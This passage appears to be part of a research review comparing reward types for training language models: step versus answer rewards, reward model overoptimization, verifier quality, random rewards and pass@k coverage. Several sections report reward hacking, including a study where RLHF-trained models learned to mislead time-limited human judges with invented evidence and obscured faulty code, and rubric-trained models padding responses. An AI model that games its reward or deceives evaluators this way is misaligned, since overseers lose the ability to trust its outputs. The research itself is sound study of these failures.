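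A solver and a grader together reached 78.2% over 1,860 attempts, so that figure isn't comparable to a pass@1 score. It is also dated, since Qwen3-4B-Base now gets 71.6% without a grader on the same 500 problems, which became the MATH-500 benchmark.

The comparison of the two large reward models was also confounded, because the outcome reward model had a training set about ten times larger, with solutions that had not been selected for being convincing. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison with small reward models, using the large process reward model in place of annotators. The small models trained on identical solutions and differed only in their labels. Those trained on step labels picked right answers more often at every data size. This is good evidence that step labels train a better reward model, although the labels here came from a model rather than from people.

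The process reward model also did better on 234 questions from recent exams in calculus, chemistry, physics and competition mathematics. With 100 solutions per question, it chose correctly on 72.9%, against 63.8% for the outcome reward model and 61.3% for majority voting. However, *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites a 2024 finding by Zheng and colleagues that process reward models typically fail to generalize to mathematics harder than GSM8K and MATH, where they did worse than language models prompted to criticize a solution step by step.

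### Exam scores before and after RLHF

Both of these experiments used correctness labels, whereas ordinary RLHF uses preferences between whole responses. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reports the effect of ordinary RLHF on GPT-4's scores in the multiple-choice parts of a collection of academic and professional exams. The average score was 73.7% before RLHF and 74.0% after.

A large amount of ordinary RLHF left average exam performance about the same as it was after pretraining. However, an average can hide gains on some exams and losses on others, and multiple-choice questions are a poor test of long chains of reasoning. OpenAI was also using RLHF to make responses fit what users wanted, so the result doesn't show what preference training aimed at reasoning would do.

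RLHF did considerably improve GPT-4's performance on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats popular misconceptions. But the model's confidence in its multiple-choice answers, which had closely matched its accuracy before RLHF, matched it much less well afterward. Eighteen months later, o1's scores on the AIME suggested that reinforcement learning on chains of thought could greatly improve exam results.

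### When a reward model stops helping

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured where the gains from longer training against a reward model end. Collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the human. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels, then used PPO to train a language model against one of the smaller models. This let them compare the score that training was maximizing with the gold score it was supposed to improve.

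The first kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the results, and this $\beta$ is unrelated to the weight of the KL penalty. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. By the formula, the whole gain is gone at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta}$, about 2.7 times as far from the start, so the score falls more gradually than it rose. When Gao and colleagues instead picked the best of $n$ responses, the curve was $d(\alpha - \beta d)$, a symmetrical arch. (The first formula can't be right very close to zero, where its slope is infinite.)

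More comparisons and larger reward models led to higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models were barely better than chance. A KL penalty didn't improve the gold score at any given distance from the starting model. It only kept the model closer to that starting point, much as stopping early would. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may be sensitive to their settings.

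These experiments used general instructions rather than reasoning problems, and a model rather than people judged quality. They still show why Lightman and colleagues' result doesn't settle whether process reward models are good training targets. When a grader ranks a fixed set of solutions, its mistakes can have only a limited effect, but reinforcement learning can keep changing the solutions until they exploit those mistakes.

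Later work found the same rise and fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same formula to methods that train directly on preference pairs without a separate reward model, with GPT-4 as the judge of quality. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) measured how the peak changes with more feedback, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak grew roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. If the gain is exactly proportional to that quantity, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million increases the gain by only 41%.

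The slow growth is more certain than the exact curve. For the smallest reward models, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well, and under it the same thousandfold increase would double the gain. Aouad and colleagues also selected and reweighted existing responses instead of training a policy, so their law still needs to be tested in real reinforcement learning.

### Judges short of time

Even a perfect copy of human judgment would contain human mistakes. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether models learn to exploit those mistakes during training. The first task used QuALITY, a reading test. A model picked one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and judges had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The second task used APPS, a programming benchmark. The model wrote a program, and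 judges had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, during which they could run it and write their own tests. The judges were 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience, and each task used 250 questions.

| Task and training reward | Judges' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs judged correct, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, reward model for this task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
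| QuALITY, reward model for general preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| APPS, two simplest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed, but judges' approval rates rose by 6 to 14 percentage points in all three cases. In the first row, the judges became less accurate than chance. The trained models argued more consistently for wrong answers and supported them with more convincing invented evidence. Their faulty programs were harder to read and more often passed the judges' own tests.

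Wen and colleagues didn't have enough human ratings to train a reward model for programming, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, which was close to how their judges checked programs. This reward was more like a very weak verifier than human feedback. When they rewarded true correctness instead, correctness improved and the wrong outputs misled judges far less often. The quality of the check seems to matter more here than whether it came from a person.

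The QuALITY results have a more serious problem. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the training code cut the passages so short that about 86–88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. The reward models never received the passage. The model therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, so persuasion was the main way to earn reward.

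Chandna and colleagues used full passages, a newer Llama model and a few other changes, and found that training against the general reward model raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they put the missing-passage problems back but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming model.

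In a reply published with the LessWrong version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, Wen and colleagues defended the design. They wrote that many developers cut long inputs, and that hiding the passage imitates people who have no time to read it. This fairly describes some human feedback, but a reader of the original paper would have taken the setup for ordinary RLHF, and results from the repaired version suggest the opposite conclusion. The QuALITY result is best read as showing what training does when the grader cannot check the facts, and it provides little evidence of how often that happens in practice.

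### Why DeepSeek limited preference rewards

DeepSeek-AI confined preference rewards to the last part of R1's training because of reward hacking. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, it kept learned reward models away from reasoning tasks partly because retraining them would have taken a lot of computing power and complicated the process.

Even in that last part, DeepSeek-AI restricted what the preference reward could influence. The helpfulness reward model graded only the summary that follows the reasoning, so that it would interfere less with the reasoning. Its training pairs contained no reasoning questions, and the preferred and rejected responses had similar lengths to keep the model from rewarding longer text. The team based these choices on what it saw in its own runs. Its experience is useful evidence about training at scale, but doesn't show how much worse a preference reward would have done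 on reasoning.

### Step rewards without human judges

DeepSeek-AI also gave up on process rewards. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the team found it hard to define a single step in general reasoning and to judge whether a step was correct, and it concluded that a learned step grader inevitably leads to reward hacking. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) similarly objects that process reward models bring back the weakness that answer checks had removed.

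Other researchers labeled steps automatically instead of using human annotators. Math-Shepherd, a 2023 method described in *LeanPRM* (2026), continues a solution several times from a given step and judges the step by whether the continuations reach the right answer. *LeanPRM* uses labels from the proof checker Lean to train a verifier that checks ordinary mathematical prose.

Theory also gives a reason to doubt that step labels are essential. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proves that learning from outcomes needs more data than learning from step scores by at most a factor that grows polynomially with the number of steps. The proof assumes that the training data cover good behavior well enough, which they don't when every attempt at a problem fails. The polynomial factor can also be large. If it were the square of the number of steps, a 30-step problem could need up to 900 times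 as much data.

In the latest direct comparison, rewarding steps worked better than rewarding only the answer. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (Palandye, Glick and Kaul, July 2026) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on GSM8K. Accuracy was 63.7% with rewards only for steps and 53.8% with rewards only for the answer. Mixing the two gave 61.1% with 90% of the weight on steps, 57.4% with equal weights, and 49.3% with 10% on steps.

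A ten-point gap on 1,319 test questions is too large to come from the choice of questions. But each figure comes from a single training run, so nobody knows how much of the gap would remain if the training were repeated. Oddly, a small step reward did worse than none, which may mean that the two signals conflict or that results vary by several points from run to run.

Higher accuracy did not come with better reasoning. In a sample of 45 questions, 22% of the step-rewarded model's solutions were logically valid, compared with 40% of the answer-rewarded model's. The paper's abstract reports the opposite. The step-rewarded model wrote much longer solutions, which sometimes contradicted themselves.

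In this experiment, a program, rather than a person or learned model, judged the steps by comparing each calculation with GSM8K's reference solution. The step reward therefore used far more information than the answer check did, which may explain the gain. A developer could get that information only for problems that already have a worked solution.

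## Trials that change only the reward

Several trials from 2025 and 2026 kept most parts of training other than the reward fixed, so they come closer to isolating its effect than DeepSeek-AI's large training runs or comparisons of released models do. In the best-controlled trial, training with a reward model improved mathematical performance almost as much as training with an answer check, even when nearly all the prompts were ordinary chat requests. The other trials give reasons to doubt that this result holds in general.

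### The same recipe with different graders

Yin and colleagues started their main runs from Qwen3-4B-Base, used PPO without a KL penalty, and made 15 passes through 5,000 prompts. They varied only the prompts and the grader. The prompts were competition problems from MATH, known-answer questions from many subjects (mostly science and engineering), or open-ended chat requests, such as asking for affordable places to stay in Hong Kong.

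A rule-based program checked the mathematics answers, and a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier model checked the mixed-subject answers. The alternative grader was Skywork-Reward-V2, an 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on preference data.

| Training prompts and grader | MATH-500 | AIME | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 71.6% | 7.7% | 58.5% | 4.3% |
| Mathematics, answer check | 79.8% | 14.3% | 82.9% | 29.9% |
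| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8% | 12.5% | 81.1% | 34.3% |
| Mixed subjects, answer check | 77.6% | 12.1% | 84.2% | 35.1% |
| Mixed subjects, reward model | 78.6% | 11.4% | 78.0% | 47.8% |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2% | 11.7% | 82.3% | 61.2% |

HumanEval is the programming test introduced with Codex. AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a judge model prefers a response over one from GPT-4 Turbo, with an adjustment for length.

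The last row is surprising because only 4.4% of the chat prompts, or about 220, concerned mathematics or statistics, yet on MATH-500 this run came within 0.6 points of the mathematics run that used an answer check. That gap is too small to mean anything. When Yin and colleagues trained another configuration twice with different random seeds, the two runs differed by 2.0 points on MATH-500 and 1.5 on AIME. The answer-check run's 2.6-point lead on AIME may be real, but it amounts to about two problems out of 90.

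The crossed runs separate the effect of the grader from that of the prompts. When the model was trained on the same mathematics problems, replacing the answer check with the reward model lowered the MATH-500 score by 1.0 point and the AIME score by 1.8. With the mixed-subject questions, the same change raised MATH-500 by 1.0 point and lowered AIME by 0.7. On OlympiadBench, a harder set of competition problems, training on mathematics gained 2.6 points with the answer check but only 0.1 with the reward model. The same reward model gained 4.9 points there with chat prompts, so it can improve results on harder mathematics.

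In conversation, by contrast, runs with an answer check scored 30–35% on AlpacaEval 2 regardless of the prompts, while runs with the reward model improved steadily as the prompts became more open-ended. Training on a larger number of checkable questions would probably not have closed the gap, because General-Reasoner-4B, an earlier model trained from the same base on 46 times as many questions, scored 30.3%.

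Better formatting explains little of the mathematics gain. After chat training, the share of MATH-500 answers with reasoning errors fell from 26.6% to 20.0%, while the share with correct reasoning but a badly formatted answer fell only from 1.8% to 0.8%. Exposure to conversation also doesn't seem to be enough to produce the gain. When Yin and colleagues trained the base model to imitate 5,000 example conversations from another dataset, its MATH-500 score dropped to 46.2%.

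### Combining the rewards and adding prompts

Yin and colleagues also used both graders in one run, with equal numbers of mathematics and chat prompts. The answer check scored the mathematics half and the reward model scored the chat half. This run reached 81.0% on MATH-500 and 46.5% on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark. A run that used the reward model for both halves did slightly worse on MATH-500, at 78.6%, but better on AlpacaEval 2, at 54.0%.

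When the two rewards were used one after the other, their order affected the scores. Training on mathematics with an answer check, then on chat with the reward model, produced the study's best mathematics scores for a 4-billion-parameter model, 83.2% on MATH-500 and 14.7% on AIME, with 48.8% on AlpacaEval 2. The reverse order scored lower on MATH-500 (80.4%) and AIME (13.2%) but higher on AlpacaEval 2 (52.2%). However, these runs had twice as much training as the others. Without an equally long run on a single reward, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from combining the rewards.

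A small number of chat prompts produced most of the mathematics gain. MATH-500 accuracy reached 76.4% with 1,000 prompts, and rose only to 78.6% with 3,000 and 79.2% with 5,000. Over the same prompt counts, the AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 34.8% to 46.4% to 61.2%. Every run made 15 passes through its prompts, so larger sets also meant more updates, and either the extra prompts or the extra updates could explain the improvement.

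The pattern held for the larger Qwen3-8B-Base. Its MATH-500 score rose from 68.4% to 82.4% after training on mathematics with an answer check, and to 81.0% after training on chat with the reward model. On AIME the chat run scored higher, 15.7% against 13.5%.

Results for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a Meta model already trained to follow instructions, look similar but are much less informative. The model scored 43.6% on MATH-500 before this training. It scored 46.8% after training on mathematics with an answer check, 47.8% on mathematics with the reward model, and 47.2% on chat with the reward model. Sampling error on 500 questions is about two points at this level of accuracy, so with gains this small the trial can't detect a moderate difference between graders.

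### Reward models, verifiers and judges that reason

A trial at Meta used the same Skywork reward model and got a less favorable result. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) started from Qwen3-1.7B, which Alibaba had already trained with reinforcement learning. They trained it further on 3,000 mathematics problems for up to 1,000 steps, using several kinds of grader.

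One grader, the judge, was a 32-billion-parameter language model that wrote out its reasoning before giving a score. The team had trained it on Qwen3-1.7B's own responses, which a larger model had labeled right or wrong. The table gives the average score on five competition exams. The "hard to check" problems have answers that a rule-based program can't reliably compare with the reference.

| Grader | Saw reference answer? | Trained on easy-to-check problems | Trained on hard-to-check problems |
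|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 35.2% | 35.2% |
| Skywork reward model | No | 37.3% | 36.0% |
| Rule-based verifier | Yes | 39.6% | 35.7% |
| Reasoning judge | No | 41.2% | 43.4% |
| Reasoning judge | Yes | 40.9% | 43.2% |

On the easy-to-check problems, training with the rule-based verifier raised scores about twice as much as training with the reward model, and this comparison probably overstates the reward model's gain. Many scores on one exam, HMMT 2024, are exact multiples of one problem in 30, which would be unlikely if each were an average of 16 attempts. Without that exam, the gain is 4.7 points with the verifier and 0.2 with the reward model.

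The judge did best, but it was far larger than the model being trained and had learned to judge correctness from an even larger model. So its success doesn't show that preferences alone can teach mathematics. But a judge's usefulness didn't depend only on its size. When Aggarwal and colleagues used Qwen3-1.7B to judge its own attempts on the hard-to-check problems, without reference answers, the average rose to 38.8%. An 8-billion-parameter Llama judge reached only 35.7%.

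Verifiers also differ. In a separate experiment, Aggarwal and colleagues used three verifiers to train Qwen3-4B-Base, Yin and colleagues' main starting model. The score is an average over several mathematics and science benchmarks.

| Verifier | Trained on mostly numerical answers | Trained on complex mathematical answers |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 13.3% | 13.3% |
| Rule-based program | 28.7% | 16.3% |
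| Small verifier model (1.5 billion parameters) | 29.9% | 9.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 30.5% | 31.8% |

The complex answers included equations, matrices and piecewise functions. Training on them with the small verifier cut the model's AIME 2024 score from 12.5% to 0.4%. Yet this verifier had agreed with human labels on 83% of a set of disputed answers, and Yin and colleagues used it on their mixed-subject questions without trouble. The choice of verifier alone can change the average score by 22 points, so verifiable rewards cannot all be treated as equally reliable.

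### Written criteria where no answer is exact

A program can rarely check medical advice against a single correct answer. Developers can instead write a rubric, a list of criteria worth positive or negative points, and have a judge model check which criteria a response meets. HealthBench, a collection of 5,000 clinical conversations, scores a response by dividing its net points by the total positive points available. If a rubric gives 5 points and 3 points for desirable content and deducts 4 for a dangerous suggestion, a response that earns the 5 but makes the suggestion scores $(5-4)/8 = 12.5\%$. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) also describes a simpler method, in which the judge model uses the criteria to give the whole response one rating from 1 to 10, so nobody has to choose the points.

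*Health-SCORE* (2026) compares rubric rewards for models of two sizes. Its own method selects the criteria relevant to each request. Models trained this way scored higher on HealthBench than models trained with fixed criteria or with criteria generated automatically for each request, and were competitive with models trained on HealthBench's own request-specific rubrics. The method also improved results on a harder HealthBench subset and gave the best results at both sizes on CSEDB, a clinical benchmark with different data and criteria.

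The result on CSEDB makes it less likely that the models had learned only to satisfy one list of criteria. But the tests used rubrics too, so higher scores show that responses met more criteria, not necessarily that the clinical reasoning was sounder. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found patterns of reward hacking in a Qwen model trained on rubrics, and the same patterns, though weaker, on HealthBench. About 76% of the HealthBench criteria in that analysis reward a response for including something, so a model may be able to raise its score by including more. These trials had no exact answers to check against, so they can show which rubric works better but not whether a verifier would have worked better still.

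### Rewards that carry no information

The trials so far rest on the assumption that a model improves because its grader recognizes good responses, but this can fail for one widely used family of models. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025; not the DeepSeekMath team) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and replaced the answer check with progressively worse rewards. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500.

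| Reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| Correct answer | +29.1 points |
| Agreement with the starting model's most common answer | +27.1 points |
| Agreement with a label known to be wrong | +24.1 points |
| Random, 1 for half of all responses | +21.4 points |
| An answer placed in a box, right or wrong | +13.8 points |

The random reward was unrelated to response quality, but it produced almost three-quarters of the gain from rewarding correct answers. The wrong labels came from the model's own common answers, and Shao and colleagues suggest that many were close to correct and so still rewarded mostly sound reasoning.

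Most of the improvement seems to have come from sharpening a habit that Qwen2.5-Math-7B already had. Before training, it wrote Python code in 65% of its MATH-500 answers, predicting the output because it could not run the code. It got 60.9% of those answers right, compared with 28.0% of the others. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%. Without any training, starting each answer with a promise to use Python raised accuracy by 15 points.

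Other models did not have this habit, or used code badly. Random and wrong rewards usually left Llama models and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models unchanged or worse. The same Python sentence lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy by 21.6 points.

Random rewards push a response up as often as down on average, yet they can still favor some habits. Shao and colleagues attribute this imbalance to GRPO's cap on probability changes. With a cap of 20%, a token that starts at a probability of 50% can rise to 60% before the cap blocks further increases, but it can still fall. A token that starts at 90% never reaches its upper limit, which would be 108%. If either token falls by more than 20%, the cap blocks further decreases but allows increases. This creates a small upward bias for tokens that were already very likely. In runs without the cap, accuracy rose or fell by chance.

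The first version of *Spurious Rewards* presented the results as a sign that RLVR brings out abilities learned in pretraining. Shao and colleagues are more cautious in a February 2026 revision, writing that random-reward gains on Qwen models don't reflect real improvements in capability.

### Test problems the model had seen

The likely answers may also have been memorized. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the problem word for word 54.6% of the time and correctly answered 53.6% of these incomplete problems. Llama-3.1-8B's figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. Qwen's fell to 0% and 2% on LiveMathBench problems released after the model.

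This is strong evidence that MATH-500 problems were in Qwen2.5's training data, but weaker evidence that memorization caused the gains from random rewards. Wu and colleagues therefore also trained the model on newly generated arithmetic problems with five or ten steps. Correct rewards steadily improved performance on these problems, while random rewards produced small, unstable gains at best, and rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse. Shao and colleagues' AIME results also suggest that memorization caused the gains. Random rewards added 10.2 points on the 2024 exam, but on the 2025 exam, written after the models' training data ended, spurious rewards changed scores by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

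Wu and colleagues also found that, before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did much worse on MATH-500 with problems in Alibaba's official chat format than with the plain text. Much of the apparent gain from training only brought the model back to what it could already do without that format.

Neither memory nor the cap seems to fully explain the gains from random rewards. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) report such gains in Llama and QwQ models too, and calculate that the bias from the cap is too small to be a useful signal. They argue that stronger models benefit more because they produce fewer wrong responses for a random reward to reinforce.

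Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Probe with Participation Trophies* with two checkpoints of OLMo-2, one from the end of its main pretraining and one from shortly afterward, when the developers had begun adding high-quality and task-focused text. Both checkpoints trained on the same responses with the same random rewards. When those responses came from the later checkpoint, it gained an average of 13.7 points on newly generated arithmetic word problems, while the earlier one gained 2.9. Since the responses were identical, the gain must also depend on the model being trained.

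The results of random-reward training also vary widely between runs. With responses from the earlier checkpoint, the later one's best run out of 16 rose from 13.5% to 80.0%, but its average gain was 4.5 points. Mao and colleagues emphasize the best runs because they want to know what a model can reach. A developer could find such a run only by testing each one against correct answers, which are the information that the random reward left out. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of unreliable verifiers, treats the cause of these gains as an open question. Whatever the cause, a gain on an old benchmark is evidence that an ordinary reward taught the model something only if a random reward fails to produce the same gain.

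### Does the type of reward matter?

Yin and colleagues conclude that gains on checkable tasks depend little on whether the grader is a verifier or a reward model. Their data support this for short training runs on small Qwen base models. The evidence is much weaker for the broader conclusion that the type of reward hardly matters, partly because they ran no random-reward control. Nobody knows how much of their eight-point gain on MATH-500 depended on an informative grader. The control would have taken little compute, since each of their 4-billion-parameter runs took about three hours on eight GPUs.

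Contamination is a concern here too, because Wu and colleagues found similar memorization in Qwen3. But it can't account for all of the gain. Both the mathematics run with an answer check and the chat run beat the base model at pass@1 on AIME 2026, which was held after Alibaba released Qwen3.

Much of the improvement came early in training. In separate runs that made one pass through the prompts, MATH-500 accuracy reached 75.6% with mathematics prompts and an answer check, and 77.2% with chat prompts and the reward model. After only four batches of responses, that is about half of the final gain in the first setup and three-quarters in the second. A model is unlikely to learn much new mathematics from so little practice, so training more likely brought out abilities that the base model already had but used unreliably. Many different rewards may be able to do that.

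The base model's scores are also an unreliable baseline. Yin and colleagues measured Qwen3-4B-Base at 43.4% on GPQA Diamond, while Aggarwal and colleagues measured it at 18.1%, which is worse than guessing. On HumanEval, Qwen3-8B-Base began at 32.9%, well below the smaller model's 58.5%, but reached about 90% after chat training. These scores depend heavily on how a model formats its answers. Yin and colleagues checked for formatting errors on MATH-500, but better formatting may explain more of the large gains in programming than of the gains in mathematics.

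The reward model may also encode some aspects of correctness, a possibility Yin and colleagues raise. People usually prefer a right answer to a wrong one when they can tell the difference, and a model trained on their choices can learn to do the same. On mathematics problems, it would then work as a noisy verifier that needs no answer key, and the trial would compare two sources of information about correctness rather than correctness with human taste. Measuring how often Skywork-Reward-V2 ranks right answers above wrong ones on the training problems would help settle this.

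Reward models aren't interchangeable. Yin and colleagues got about the same results with smaller reward models from the same Skywork family (78.6% and 80.0% on MATH-500). But when Aggarwal and colleagues used Athene-RM-8B, a different general-purpose reward model, to train Qwen3-1.7B on hard-to-check problems, Qwen's exam average fell from 35.2% to 29.8%.

The two Skywork trials provide the best evidence that the grader matters more once the easy gains are gone. In one, the reward model improved an untrained base model almost as much as an answer check did. In the other, it added almost nothing to a model that had already been through reinforcement learning, while a rule-based verifier still helped. This reading is plausible, but the comparison is not controlled, because the trials also differ in model size, algorithm, training problems and test conditions. Longer training could widen the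 gap, since a policy has more time to exploit a reward model's mistakes. Yin and colleagues stopped after 60 batches and limited responses to 3,072 tokens, which left little room for the long chains of thought that R1-Zero developed over 10,400 steps.

A decisive trial would train a stronger model on the same problems separately with an answer check, a reward model and a random reward, and continue each run until scores stopped rising. It would also need to measure more than pass@1. On AIME 2026, Qwen3-4B-Base solved 11 of the 30 problems at least once in 32 attempts, compared with 9 after mathematics training with an answer check and 8 after chat training with the reward model. Both trained models scored higher than the base model across all three AIME exams combined, so the base model's lead on AIME 2026 may be chance.

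## Sampling tests of whether training solves new problems

If training only sharpens a model, the base model should solve the same problems given enough attempts. Yin and colleagues' count on AIME 2026 fits that idea but is far too small to settle it. Other researchers have run the same comparison with more problems, more models and up to 1,024 attempts per problem.

### Base models catch up

A study by Yue and colleagues started the dispute. For mathematics, they compared Llama-3.1-8B and three sizes of Qwen2.5 with versions that another group had trained by GRPO on GSM8K and MATH, rewarding only correct answers. They also tested two models known for strong AIME results, a programming model trained on 12,000 coding problems, a stronger 14-billion-parameter programming model, and a model that answers geometry questions about images. Each model made 128 attempts per problem on most of the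 mathematics tests and 1,024 on the hardest ones.

The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts and then took the lead. On Minerva, a set of university-level science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. Raising the success rate on a problem always raises its pass@k, so the base models could overtake the trained ones only if training lowered the success rate on some problems. Yue and colleagues confirmed this by finding that more problems had a success rate of zero after training than before.

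They also listed which problems each model solved. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. On about 50 consecutive problems from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the untrained model solved 23 and the trained one solved 20, including one that the untrained model missed.

To see how the gap develops, the team trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems from the Omni-MATH collection and tested it on 821 others.

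| GRPO steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% | 95.4% |

The last 300 steps raised pass@1 by 16 points on the training problems but by only 3 on the new ones, and coverage of the new problems fell by more than 4 points. For anyone who can check answers easily, that loss of coverage outweighs the gain in pass@1.

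The table gives less support to the claim that base models "consistently surpass" trained ones. At step 150 the loss of coverage on new problems is under a point, and on MATH-500 the trained model is ahead. The team also tried five algorithms besides GRPO. All six beat the base model on MATH-500 at 256 attempts, by 0.2 to 1.2 points, and on the new Omni-MATH problems they ranged from 2.1 points behind to 0.6 ahead. Coverage seems to shrink with longer training on a narrow set of problems, and a short run may barely reduce it.

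The obvious explanations account for only part of the erosion in coverage. When Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's sampling temperature until its responses were as varied as the base model's, coverage improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. Sampling 32 attempts per problem during training instead of 8 also helped a little. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.001 left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower. A weight this small may be too weak to preserve variety.

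### What a stronger teacher adds

Yue and colleagues also tested distillation, which is supervised fine-tuning on responses from a stronger model. They used a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's chains of thought. Its pass@k curve lay well above the base model's at every number of attempts, while the curve of a version trained by reinforcement learning fell below the base model's as the number of attempts grew. They conclude that distillation can add reasoning patterns the base model lacked, which current RLVR doesn't do.

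The contrast is real, but the two models differed in the information they received as well as in how they were trained. The distilled model was trained on worked solutions from a far larger model, R1, while the other received feedback only on whether its own answers were right. R1 itself gained much of its skill through reinforcement learning. The result therefore shows that a small model gains more from a strong model's solutions than from reinforcement learning alone, but not how much reinforcement learning can improve a strong model.

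### Counting only sound reasoning

Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A model that guessed at random would have a 12% chance of hitting the right answer at least once in 128 attempts, and a 64% chance in 1,024. Real models don't guess uniformly, but a base model with a weaker understanding of the problem may get a good part of its coverage from lucky guesses.

To reduce lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues removed the AIME problems that Qwen2.5-7B could sometimes answer without any reasoning. They found a similar crossover on the remaining 18 of 30 problems. They then read every successful response to the hardest of these. The base model had at least one sound chain of thought for five of six problems, and the trained model for four of six, with a seventh problem excluded as ambiguous. On the hardest GSM8K problems, the base model had at least one for 24 of 25 and the trained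 model for 23 of 25. The crossover also appeared in programming, where correct answers are harder to get by luck because a program must pass every test.

Thousands of responses are too many to check by hand, so Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026; not the team that studied misled judges) automated the checking in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. Their stricter measure, CoT-pass@k, counts an attempt as correct only if both the answer and the chain of thought are correct. An 8-billion-parameter reasoning model judged each chain three times. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained with DAPO, the same kind of pair that Yue's team had used. Under ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up on AIME 2024 and 2025, but under CoT-pass@k the trained model stayed ahead all the way to 1,024 attempts. On easier tests such as MATH-500,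 the stricter measure made little difference because the base model could already solve nearly every problem with sound reasoning.

This is the best reply on the question of guessing, and it probably means that the crossover on AIME overstates what the base model can do. Its weak point is the judge, because even a small rate of wrongly approved chains produces many false successes over 1,024 attempts. The judge may also grade a base model's untidy responses more harshly than a trained model's cleaner ones. Either bias could decide the result at a thousand attempts, though neither would matter much at ten.

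### Longer training and less familiar tasks

Yue's training problems were all of a type familiar to the base models. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia (2025) trained for longer on more varied problems. They started from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 and trained it for more than 2,000 steps on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. To keep the run from stalling, they used a KL penalty and periodically replaced the reference model with a recent copy of the policy.

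Pass@1 rose by about 15 points in mathematics and about 55 on the logic puzzles. Coverage at large $k$ shrank or stayed level on some tasks, many of them mathematical, as Yue's team had found. On other tasks it rose early in training and then stopped, and on a third group it kept rising. The largest gains came on tasks where the starting model was weakest, including puzzles it had failed on every attempt.

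*ProRL* is therefore good evidence against a general rule that RLVR can't widen coverage, but weaker evidence about hard mathematics. *MATH-Beyond* (2025) collects 181 high-school competition problems that stronger models such as GPT-5 mini solve reliably. Each problem went unsolved in about 1,024 attempts by at least one of a range of base models with up to 8 billion parameters. The released *ProRL* model did poorly on these problems even with 1,024 attempts, and so did another well-known model of the same size.

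Cheng and colleagues found both outcomes with the same training method. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google model already tuned to follow instructions, on 48,000 mathematics problems. Training ran for 200 steps of GRPO, with 512 problems per step and 16 attempts at each problem. A second Qwen run added 5,000 coding problems. The most common result, especially in mathematics, was a higher pass@1 and a lower pass@1024.

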